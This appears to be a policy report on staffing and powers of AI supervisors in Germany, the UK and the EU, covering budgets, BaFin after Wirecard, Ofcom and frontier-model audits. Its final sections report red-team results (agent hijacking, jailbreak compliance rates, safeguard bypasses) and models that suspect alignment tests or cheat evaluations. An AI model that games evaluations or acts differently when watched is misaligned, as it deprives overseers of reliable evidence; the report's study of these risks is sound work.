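The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates energy and telephone networks, supervises AI only where no other authority is responsible, and other authorities are responsible for large areas. Those that already check machines, toys or medical devices, many of them run by the states, now also check the AI inside those products. The government argues that an inspector can't judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine it controls, and that companies would rather deal with an office they know.

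BaFin supervises only AI that is directly connected with regulated financial business. If a bank uses AI to choose job applicants, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible. The Bundesrat, the upper chamber made up of state governments, wanted BaFin to supervise all the AI in a bank. The federal government refused because BaFin would have had to build expertise far outside its field.

EU law requires a fully independent supervisor for AI in policing, border control, courts and elections. The Bundesnetzagentur therefore has a separate chamber, made up of its president and vice-presidents, which takes no instructions from ministers. But under the bill, the Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can enforce the AI Act against federal tax offices. If the two don't agree within a set period, the ministry takes over the case, even though the tax offices report to it.

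The government believes the constitution requires the states to supervise their own public bodies, including municipalities, because a federal agency may not oversee state authorities. For the same reason, the new coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur can advise state authorities but can't decide anything for them.

The Bundesrat would have preferred more central supervision. In an opinion that the Bundesregierung (2026) published with its reply, the states warned of fragmented supervision, conflicting interpretations and duplicated work in a field short of specialists. For example, a single state develops tax software that all 16 then use, so up to 16 authorities might have to assess the same system. The states proposed that one assessment should count for all of them, and the government promised to look into it. In October 2025 the states had also asked the federation to take over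 supervising AI in products, but the Bundesregierung declined.

The government had made much the same argument. It decided against giving the sensitive cases to the data protection authorities partly because Germany will have too few AI specialists, and several authorities would compete for them. That is a good reason to concentrate the work, but it applies equally to the states.

The Bundestag made the arrangement somewhat easier to run by adding a joint federal-state committee on AI. It also kept a "one-stop shop" as a later goal in a resolution passed with the law (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026).

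### The staffing estimate

German ministries have to estimate what a new law will cost the administration. For the KI-MIG, the estimate was about €49 million a year, of which the states and municipalities would bear about €33 million. The government listed the posts it thought the federal bodies needed, except for BaFin and the anti-discrimination agency. For those two and for the states, it gave working time, which can be converted into posts at the estimate's rate of 1,600 hours each.

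| Body | Estimated posts | Cost per year | Main work under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 (33.2 specialists, 9.8 support) | €10.3 million | General supervision, complaints, coordination |
| BaFin | About 20, converted from hours | €2.1 million | AI in financial business |
| BSI, the federal IT security office | 13 | €1.3 million | Cybersecurity questions, expert reports |
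| ZITiS, which develops IT for the security agencies | 8 | €1.0 million | Advice on AI used by police and security agencies |
| Federal institute for occupational safety | 5 | €0.4 million | Passing warnings about unsafe systems to the EU |
| Federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | €0.5 million | Joint guidance and difficult cases |
| Federal anti-discrimination agency | About 2.5, converted from hours | €0.2 million | Exchanging information with supervisors |
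| States and municipalities | About 230, converted from hours | €33.1 million | AI in products, public bodies and media |

Most of the staff would work for the states, generally in a lower career grade than their federal counterparts. In the Bundesnetzagentur's estimate for market surveillance, 73% of the hours go to officials in the highest career grade, which normally requires a master's degree. For the states the figure is 14%, and officials one grade lower do nearly all the rest. This makes sense if state inspectors mainly add a few AI questions to their usual product checks, but less so if they have to examine machine-learning systems themselves, in which case they will depend heavily on the coordination centre's advice.

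The states doubt the estimates of what supervision will cost them. Officials collected figures in October 2025 and January 2026 from states that account for 76.5% of the market surveillance work, then scaled them up. The Bundesrat said that the deadlines were too short for a valid estimate and that nobody knew yet how the supervision would work in practice. In particular, it said that the one-off cost of €28,000 for all the states, or €1,750 each, did not reflect reality. The federal government replied that it had no concrete evidence of a mistake. It also refused to reimburse the states, since under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks.

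The Bundesrat is almost certainly right that the one-off estimate is too low, because €1,750 wouldn't pay for a good computer and a training course. The annual figure is harder to judge. It may well be too low, because the estimate covers only costs that arise from German decisions, such as naming an authority. It leaves out costs that the government attributes to the EU regulation itself, including many of those for high-risk systems and regulatory sandboxes.

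In June the Bundestag's budget committee updated the federal figures. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 45 posts, 35.2 for specialists and 9.8 for support staff, and puts the total cost at €49.4 million a year. The committee had already accounted for the EU's postponement of the high-risk duties, so the later start did not reduce the number of posts.

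### From posts to cases

Whether 45 posts are enough depends on how many cases they have to handle. In the March estimate, the Bundesnetzagentur spends 28,480 hours a year on market surveillance in the narrow sense, which means checking AI systems and ordering corrections. That equals 17.8 posts, including a share of the support staff.

The next step would be to divide those hours by the time one case takes, but the government didn't estimate that time. It counted the whole year's work as a single case, as it did for almost every other task. It explained that the authorities had no comparable earlier work to go by, and that cases would differ so much that an estimate for a typical one would only look precise.

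The only real case count for a federal body covers BaFin's cooperation with other authorities. BaFin expects ten cases a year, each taking 2,950 minutes, or about 49 hours. The total of 492 hours is less than a third of a post, and one official working on nothing else could handle about 32 cases a year. But these cases are mostly about keeping supervision consistent across authorities, and an investigation in which a company disputes the findings would surely take much longer.

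The number of high-risk systems the agency can examine in 28,480 hours a year depends on how long each examination takes, and that figure is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that a full examination takes 400 hours, including the documents, the tests, the company's reply and the decision. The agency could then examine about 71 systems a year. If companies fight back and each case takes 1,600 hours, it could examine fewer than 18. Seventy-one examinations a year might be enough to make companies careful, but 18 for the whole of Germany probably would not be, especially if the agency must also spend some of those hours on inquiries that come to nothing.

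According to the other entries, the agency would need nearly six posts to receive complaints and pass them on, and fewer than two to impose fines. Almost six more would deal with companies that want to test high-risk systems under real conditions before putting them on the market. These companies must submit a plan, and if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the law treats the test as approved. With too few staff, tests would therefore go ahead without anyone having looked at the plans.

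The government wrote in the bill that internal staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialisation in particular areas of AI, and that the coordination centre will have to bring in outside experts. It hopes to need fewer outside experts as its officials learn.

The Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that checks the cost estimates in German bills, did not object to the method but called these figures especially uncertain. It wants the Federal Statistical Office to measure the real costs soon. It also recommended a general review of how Germany divides market and data protection supervision, because it saw a risk of fragmented and duplicated structures.

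### Posts in the budget

The KI-MIG created no posts. Under the government's bill, the responsible ministries are to find the posts and the money in their own budgets, with the details left to budget negotiations in the coming years. The coalition parties on the budget committee declared the law compatible with the federal budget, against the votes of the Greens and the AfD, but this provided no funding.

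The best figure for staff in place comes from the government, which told the Bundestag that on 1 January 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur had the equivalent of 34.18 full-time employees working on supervision under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That is about one fewer than the 35.2 specialists in the June estimate for AI alone, and these employees can't stop supervising platforms. The estimate assumed that the costs would begin in 2026.

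The 2027 budget doesn't seem to close the gap. *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026), an August article in the specialist news service Tagesspiegel Background, reported that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. It listed the AI Act among the agency's new tasks and called the shortfall against the calculated need huge. The agency's duties had meanwhile grown again. It became the main supervisor for the EU's Data Act in 2026 and expected to take on the rules on political advertising. Like NIST, the agency is a case of policy accumulation.

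A general shortage of posts is only a partial explanation. The draft budget for 2027 requires a two percent cut in federal posts, slightly less than the previous requirement, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026). But INSM (2026), an employer-funded lobby group that wants a smaller state, counted 310,487 planned posts in the same draft and complained that this was about 12,000 more than in the last year of the previous coalition. Its count suggests that the government found posts for the work it considered urgent.

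For the Bundesnetzagentur, authorised posts are a bigger obstacle than money. With enough money the agency can buy software and hire consultants, but it needs authorised posts to take on permanent officials. In November the budget committee approved €1.52 billion for the digital ministry, €72 million more than the government had asked for, the Bundestag reported. The ministry's budget is supposed to cover the agency's AI costs, and the increase alone is more than four times the yearly federal cost of the KI-MIG.

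The IT security office, BSI, has done better. The government plans 141 posts there for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital components. That is more than three times the estimate for AI at the Bundesnetzagentur. *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), by the German digital industry's association Bitkom, shows the BSI's specialist spending rising by €58 million to €154 million, which Bitkom welcomes as a sign of the office's growing duties. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the government, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers a far larger range of products, from routers to smart watches. But if a product falls under both that law and the AI Act and counts as high-risk AI, the authority responsible for its AI also checks whether it meets its cybersecurity duties. Most of the duties for such products under both laws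 begin in December 2027 or later.

Waiting to hire is defensible. Until December 2027 the Bundesnetzagentur has only the bans and the transparency rules to enforce, so it would be odd to pay 45 people to supervise duties that don't apply yet. The AI Office in Brussels has also taken over some of the systems the agency expected to supervise. But new staff need time to learn the work, and if no more posts are added until the 2028 budget, the agency will be advertising them after the high-risk duties have begun.

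BaFin could be better prepared than the agency at the centre of the system, and its funding may be the simplest explanation. Banks, insurers and other supervised firms pay for BaFin through levies, and the KI-MIG lets it charge them for AI supervision in the same way. Its 20 or so posts for this work therefore don't have to compete with other ministries' requests in the federal budget.

### Wirecard and the reform of BaFin

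BaFin also has recent experience of the results of thin, divided supervision. Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's leading share index, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Financial Times journalists had been reporting irregularities for years.

At the time, Germany checked listed companies' accounts in two stages. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body with about 15 employees, examined them first, and BaFin could normally step in only if a company refused to cooperate or disputed the result. BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard in February 2019. According to press reports, the panel left the case largely to one person, and it had not finished when the company collapsed 16 months later. The panel had no power to search offices or seize records, so it worked mainly with what Wirecard gave it.

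More examiners might have found the fraud sooner, but there were other failures too. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. BaFin responded to the press reports by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. It also treated the parent company as a technology business and directly supervised only its bank, so nobody oversaw the group as a whole.

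A 2021 law abolished the two-stage system. Since January 2022 BaFin has been solely responsible for checking listed companies' accounts. It can open a forensic examination itself, question third parties such as banks and suppliers, search premises with a judge's approval and tell the public about a case earlier. BaFin also got a new president and more specialists in accounting fraud. Because the reform also clarified responsibility and strengthened BaFin's powers, it is hard to say how much the extra staff contributed.

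The KI-MIG gives AI supervisors much stronger powers than the old accounting panel had. They can demand documents, inspect business premises and test systems remotely. But responsibility is more divided than it was for Wirecard. If a city-run hospital uses a faulty AI system, the medical device authority, the state's supervisor for public bodies and the data protection authority may each have reason to act or to assume that another will. The Bundesnetzagentur can bring them together but can't order any of them to open a case. The government has promised to evaluate the whole structure, including the authorities' resources, by the summer of 2029.

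## The United Kingdom's testing institute and its regulators

Germany's AI authorities have legal powers but are waiting for staff. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has staff who understand AI but no legal powers. Regulators such as Ofcom, which covers communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which covers data protection, have legal powers but usually employ far fewer people who understand AI.

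### How AISI grew

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park AI safety summit. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its work. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces a ministerial answer from that October, which lists cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. When they renamed it, ministers said the institute would not work on bias or free speech, so those problems fall to the regulators.

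| Period | Staff and money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million to start | Companies promise access at the summit |
| 2024 | More than 30 technical staff | Some developers withhold models before release |
| Year to March 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | Agreements with the major developers; over 30 models tested since the start |
| October 2026 | Another £120 million announced | Still voluntary |

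The figure of 30 comes from an early page by the AI Security Institute, and the later figure comes from the accounts of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). Neither figure includes policy and support staff. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called the testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

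The Associated Press's comparison suggests that AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. That would be roughly £60 million a year, or up to £600,000 for each technical employee. Their salaries can account for only part of that, so much of the money must go on computing, research grants and other staff.

The new £120 million comes from the autumn Budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government has also quoted £500 million, but that figure covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as model testing.

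The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays more than most of the civil service. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at between about £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills on top of the normal salary. That was more than the EU's AI Office was offering. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Access by agreement

At first, companies did not always keep their promises. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary report that found the institute could not get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. The MPs wanted the government to name any company that had refused access.

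Access has improved since then. DSIT's accounts mention agreements with the major frontier developers, and a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI gets early access because developers respect it. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the institute as it is. Companies may show scientists more than they would show an inspector who could fine them, and AISI could lose some goodwill if it became a regulator.

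But AISI relies on goodwill and has no right to see a model. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, MPs praised AISI's work and listed what voluntary cooperation can't guarantee: access before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. The last matters most because if AISI's testers thought a model too dangerous to release and its developer disagreed, the institute could warn ministers but couldn't order the developer to wait.

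AISI's access to models may also depend on the US government. In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The US government had briefly restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, so even a British institute with excellent engineers could have to wait for US officials to allow access.

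A British law would not completely remove that dependence. The committee points out that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. The EU requires companies to follow its rules if they want to sell in its market. Britain could do the same, but its market is much smaller, and a company might release a model there late or not at all.

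AISI's place in government is not very secure either. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT after becoming prime minister in July 2026, and *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes technology policy as scattered across government. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). The AI minister now attends cabinet and works from both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. So AI has gained standing while the officials who work on it have had to reorganise. AISI has no statute of its own to protect its remit, which ministers have already changed once.

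AISI's independence from companies is harder to judge. The government announced the institute's new funding together with an AI laboratory for biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, also asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), how Matt Clifford could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Neither case directly involves AISI's testers. But because AISI relies on companies' consent, it has more to lose from annoying them than a regulator does, especially if other parts of government want favours from the same companies.

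### Regulators with powers and few specialists

The previous government's policy was to regulate most AI at the point of use. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark restated this policy and said existing regulators were best placed to do the work, according to Parallel Parliament.

Oversight by existing sector regulators suits a bank's loan software or a hospital's diagnostic tool fairly well, since the financial or medicines regulator already knows the firm and what harm to look for. It suits frontier models badly because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and, before its release, no users outside the company, so no sector regulator has an obvious reason to examine it.

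In February 2024 the government provided £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and asked about a dozen of them to publish their plans. Shared equally, the money would have given each a one-time payment of a little over £800,000. That May, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* supported the sector-by-sector approach but called the £10 million clearly insufficient. The regulators' legal powers had gaps too, and a House of Lords committee had asked for some regulators to be given investigatory and sanctioning powers, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

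The regulators vary a good deal:

- Ofcom has several dozen AI specialists by its own account, probably the strongest team among the regulators. It sets its own pay and charges fees to the industries it regulates.
- The ICO has broad powers over personal data, but using them against foreign AI companies is slow. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, and the ICO won an appeal on jurisdiction only in October 2025.
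- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has had its own data scientists since about 2019. In early 2025 it announced that it would cut roughly a tenth of its staff, shortly after ministers replaced its chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business because they wanted more emphasis on growth.
- The medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a trial scheme called AI Airlock, in which it works out with a handful of manufacturers how to test medical devices that use AI.
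- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets firms try out AI under its supervision and has avoided rules specific to AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened.

The FCA is one of the best-funded of these bodies, so the Treasury Committee's criticism is mostly about its willingness to act. At the CMA, funding and political direction changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say which matters more.

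Regulators that recruit through the civil service, including the MHRA and the CMA, face a government-wide shortage of digital staff. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data jobs advertised in civil service campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. In January 2025 the National Audit Office found that one in three government cyber security roles was vacant or held by temporary staff in 2023–24. Departments blamed salaries and the civil service's recruitment process.

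The government wants one in ten civil servants to work in digital and data roles by 2030. According to DSIT, the share was 5.2% in March 2025, up from 3.6% four years earlier. At that pace it would reach about 7% by 2030. Most of these people build and run the government's own systems, so even reaching 10% would add few AI inspectors.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so people can suffer harm and have no way to get a remedy. The committee gives the example of software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator, which Woollacott (2026) describes in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* as one "with teeth". A new regulator would be clearly responsible, but unless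 it matched AISI's pay, it would recruit from the same market in which half of the government's digital vacancies go unfilled.

### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Few British regulators have had as much time and money to prepare for a new task as Ofcom had for the Online Safety Act. The Act requires online platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children from harmful material. The government settled on Ofcom as the regulator in December 2020, almost three years before Parliament passed the Act in October 2023. By then Ofcom had about 350 people working on online safety, some of them from large technology companies, and planned to hire over 100 more. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that preparing and launching the regime would cost an estimated £169 million by March 2025, about 17 times what the government gave all the regulators combined for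 AI skills.

Even so, platforms did not have to meet the first safety duties until March 2025, 17 months after the Act became law. Ofcom first had to write codes of practice, consult on them and put them before Parliament. More staff might have shortened the drafting, but not the steps the law required.

After that Ofcom moved quickly. It opened its first investigation under the new duties in April 2025, and by early December it was investigating more than 90 sites and services. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Its fines that year were much smaller:

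- £20,000, plus a daily penalty, for the message board 4chan, which had not answered requests for information.
- £50,000 for Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site without proper age checks.
- £1 million for AVS Group, which ran pornography sites without proper age checks.

4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British law doesn't apply to it.

These were relatively easy cases to prove. A company has either answered a letter or not, and an official can visit a site to see whether it checks ages. It takes much more work to show that a large platform's risk assessment is poor or that its algorithms keep sending teenagers harmful videos. Research on overloaded officials suggests they would take the easy cases first, but a well-run regulator might also begin with them to establish its authority.

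The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, attacked Ofcom's first codes as too timid on suicide and self-harm material. Ofcom replied that the codes were a starting point and that it would add to them, and it proposed further measures in 2025. It also points to changes companies made without being fined. For example, Britain's ten most popular pornography sites all introduced age checks.

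The government's chosen measure is an Ofcom survey. In summer 2025, 66% of adults surveyed said they had come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the previous four weeks, compared with 68% a year earlier. This doesn't settle the argument, because the survey took place only a few months after the first duties began. It also counts about 50 kinds of harm, many of them legal, and covers adults, whereas much of the Act is about children.

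The Act has also drawn Ofcom into AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X after users made sexualised images of real people with Grok, the chatbot built into it. Ofcom had the staff and budget to investigate the stand-alone version of Grok in the same way, but said it lacked the legal power because the Act covers only some chatbots. DSIT's accounts describe plans to legislate so that chatbots have to comply.

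The Ofcom case partly supports funding regulators early. An agency with several hundred people can open dozens of cases within months, which the AI Office could hardly do with 71 people on enforcement. But funding did not give Ofcom a way to collect from 4chan, which has no business in Britain. Frontier developers have British customers and would find it harder to ignore a fine, though they can also afford much better lawyers than 4chan can.

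### No frontier AI bill

In July 2024 the Labour government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

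The closest thing the UK has to an AI bill is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 and Parliament has not yet passed. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and IT service providers. Companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office is considering whether the same regime could cover serious AI incidents and near misses. As it stands, the bill covers organisations that might be attacked, and would not require developers of frontier models to let anyone test them. It would also add to the work of regulators that are already busy, including the ICO, which would oversee the IT service providers.

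Burnham has put more weight on international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, set out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he has offered AISI's evaluations to companies and its expertise to other countries. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that AISI also published a letter to him on 30 November, in which it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

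MPs on the business committee want Parliament to act before then. They identified ten gaps in British law, including weak protection for whistleblowers and no definition of acceptable risk. They also suggest a general duty on developers to prevent harm, with a regulator working out the details, as under the Online Safety Act.

It is unclear who that regulator would be. AISI could take on the powers itself, but this would do some harm to its relations with developers. A separate regulator could instead order developers to give AISI access to their models and act on its findings. This would keep testing separate from punishment, and the regulator would need fewer engineers, but it would still need lawyers, investigators and enough technical staff to defend a decision in court. If Parliament passed a law in the summer of 2027 and the regulator prepared as quickly as Ofcom did, developers would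 face their first duties around the end of 2028.

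## Can public bodies check what AI developers claim?

Britain's AISI has tested more than 30 AI models without a legal right to access any of them. The EU's AI Office has had a legal right to access general-purpose models since August 2026, but it has fewer and less experienced testers. Pressure on both grew in September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

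The table divides a government audit of a frontier model into six steps and shows who could take each one in early December 2026.

| Step | European Union (AI Office) | United States (CAISI) | United Kingdom (AISI) | Germany (Bundesnetzagentur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Yes | No | No | Only for AI systems |
| Documents | Can demand them | What developers share; some states require published safety frameworks | What developers share | Can demand them for AI systems |
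| Model access | Can demand it | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | None to the underlying model |
| Tests | Own small team and outside experts | Own team and other agencies | Own team, the largest of the four | Would need outside experts |
| Standard | Code of practice for models | No binding standard | No binding standard | High-risk rules from December 2027; technical standards late |
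| Follow-up | Orders, fines, withdrawal | Persuasion | Persuasion | Orders and fines for AI systems |

Germany can do little to check developers' claims about general-purpose models because the AI Act lets only the Commission supervise them. If the Bundesnetzagentur is investigating a high-risk system and can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has 30 days to pass on any relevant information.

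### Asking for documents

The legal step of requesting information from a model developer takes lawyers and perhaps a few weeks, but no computing power. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office's request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the Office wants and the deadline. The Office may discuss the matter with the developer beforehand.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power. Virkkunen described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing those models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies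 got questions about copyright. Virkkunen said these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

The Commission did not send the security questions to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them. This seems a sensible way for a small office to work, since it reserves the formal procedure for companies where conversation hasn't been enough. The Commission did not name the companies, and the requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

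The Office chose a mild legal form. It headed the documents "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. If a developer doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request, and the developer then risks a fine for not answering.

Assessing the answers requires engineers and security specialists as well as lawyers, and it can take months. In October the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It did so because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). More than seven weeks later, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies and had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and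 Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Formal investigations could follow in December or January.

### What developers declare about themselves

The replies to these requests are also claims by the developers. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised this problem in their November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them in warning that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

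Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk evaluates the model, assesses and reduces the risks, protects the model from theft and reports serious incidents. Officials mostly see the developer's account of that work and depend on its judgement of what to report. OpenAI filed no formal report on one security incident this year, although the AI Office knew about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

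The letter asks the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

Among the claims the letter wants officials to verify, a developer's figure for the computing power used in training is much easier to check than its test results. The figure matters because the AI Act, as adopted, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires the developer to notify the Commission. An official can check the figure with simple arithmetic, given the cloud provider's bills or the data centre's records and an engineer who can read them. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 30 days, do about 10²⁵ calculations.

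Test results depend on the version of the model, the tools and time it had, and how hard the testers tried to get its best performance. A developer's summary may leave out most of these details. To check the results, officials would have to read the logs of the test runs, which can be very long, or rerun the tests themselves.

### Getting access to the model

The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel. So in an ordinary compliance case the Office has to seek information from the developer before it evaluates the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can request access through an API (the interface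 through which other software uses a model) or other technical means, including source code.

The type of access affects what testers can find out. Through an API, they usually see only the model's answers. With the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, they can examine its internal workings, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. In comments on the European Commission's draft procedural rules, Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that deeper access makes evaluations more rigorous and more credible. The draft would have let officials inspect source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

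Deeper access also costs more. An authority that holds a frontier model's weights needs powerful servers and very good security, because it becomes a target for the thieves the Commission is asking developers about. Running the tests on the developer's machines may be safer, but officials would then depend on the developer's cooperation.

CAISI and AISI get access to developers' models by agreement. In March 2026, CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers, according to NIST (2026). The agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid it to try to break a model's safeguards. In return, CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence. The arrangement costs little and seems to work quickly, but outsiders can't use the results to check the developer's public claims.

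### Running the tests

Testing takes most of the engineers and nearly all the computing power. The team has to build realistic environments for the model to work in, and it needs specialists, such as biologists and hackers, who can recognise a dangerous answer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of systemic risks. An authority's team that spent 20 working days on each model, one at a time, could test about ten or eleven a year, or fewer if it had to build new tests each time.

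CAISI runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. For cyber, chemical and biological dangers, it works with other agencies through TRAINS, a task force it chairs. The members include the NSA, the energy, defence and homeland security departments, and the National Institutes of Health. This lets a small centre borrow biologists and hackers without hiring them.

CAISI also tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It built a copy of Google's office software filled with thousands of realistic files, and a system that automatically searches for attacks, keeps improving the best ones, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. According to NIST, standard security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are against attackers who adapt. An authority that only checked a developer's benchmark scores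 could therefore confirm them all and still underestimate the risk.

CAISI's best-known results, published in September 2025, come from its tests of DeepSeek's models. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow an attacker's malicious instructions. When testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Part of CAISI's job is to promote American AI, so it is not a neutral judge of a Chinese rival. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without permission and other researchers can repeat the tests.

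AISI has tested more models than it has publicly reported on in detail. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, though some took far longer to break than others. Between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a method that worked across many harmful biological requests rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Audits need results like this so that officials can check a developer's claim that its safeguards have improved, and by how much.

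### When a model suspects a test

With more money, AISI could test more models, but it might learn less from each one than it used to. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported on a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had tested before release. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

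A model that mentions the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. Such suspicion also matters less for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, it has shown that it can, whatever it suspected. A failed attack is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have held back. In a test of behaviour, testers might leave a password where the model can find it, to see whether the model uses it without permission. If the model suspects a test and leaves the password alone, the testers learn little about what it would do in an ordinary company.

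CAISI has published research on another way tests can mislead, agents that cheat on standard evaluations to get a higher score.

Testers can respond by making their environments more realistic, as CAISI did with its office files. They can also examine the model's internal workings. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced when it suspected a test, and it then misbehaved more often in some cases. A public authority could repeat that experiment only with deep access to the model, and whatever its budget, it would need the developer's consent or a legal right to get that access. The Commission has at least noticed the problem. According to Uuk, its latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic cover reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

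### Judging the results

After the tests, somebody has to decide whether the results are bad enough to act on. This takes few people and little computing power, but those people must be senior enough to defend the decision, and they need a standard to judge the results against.

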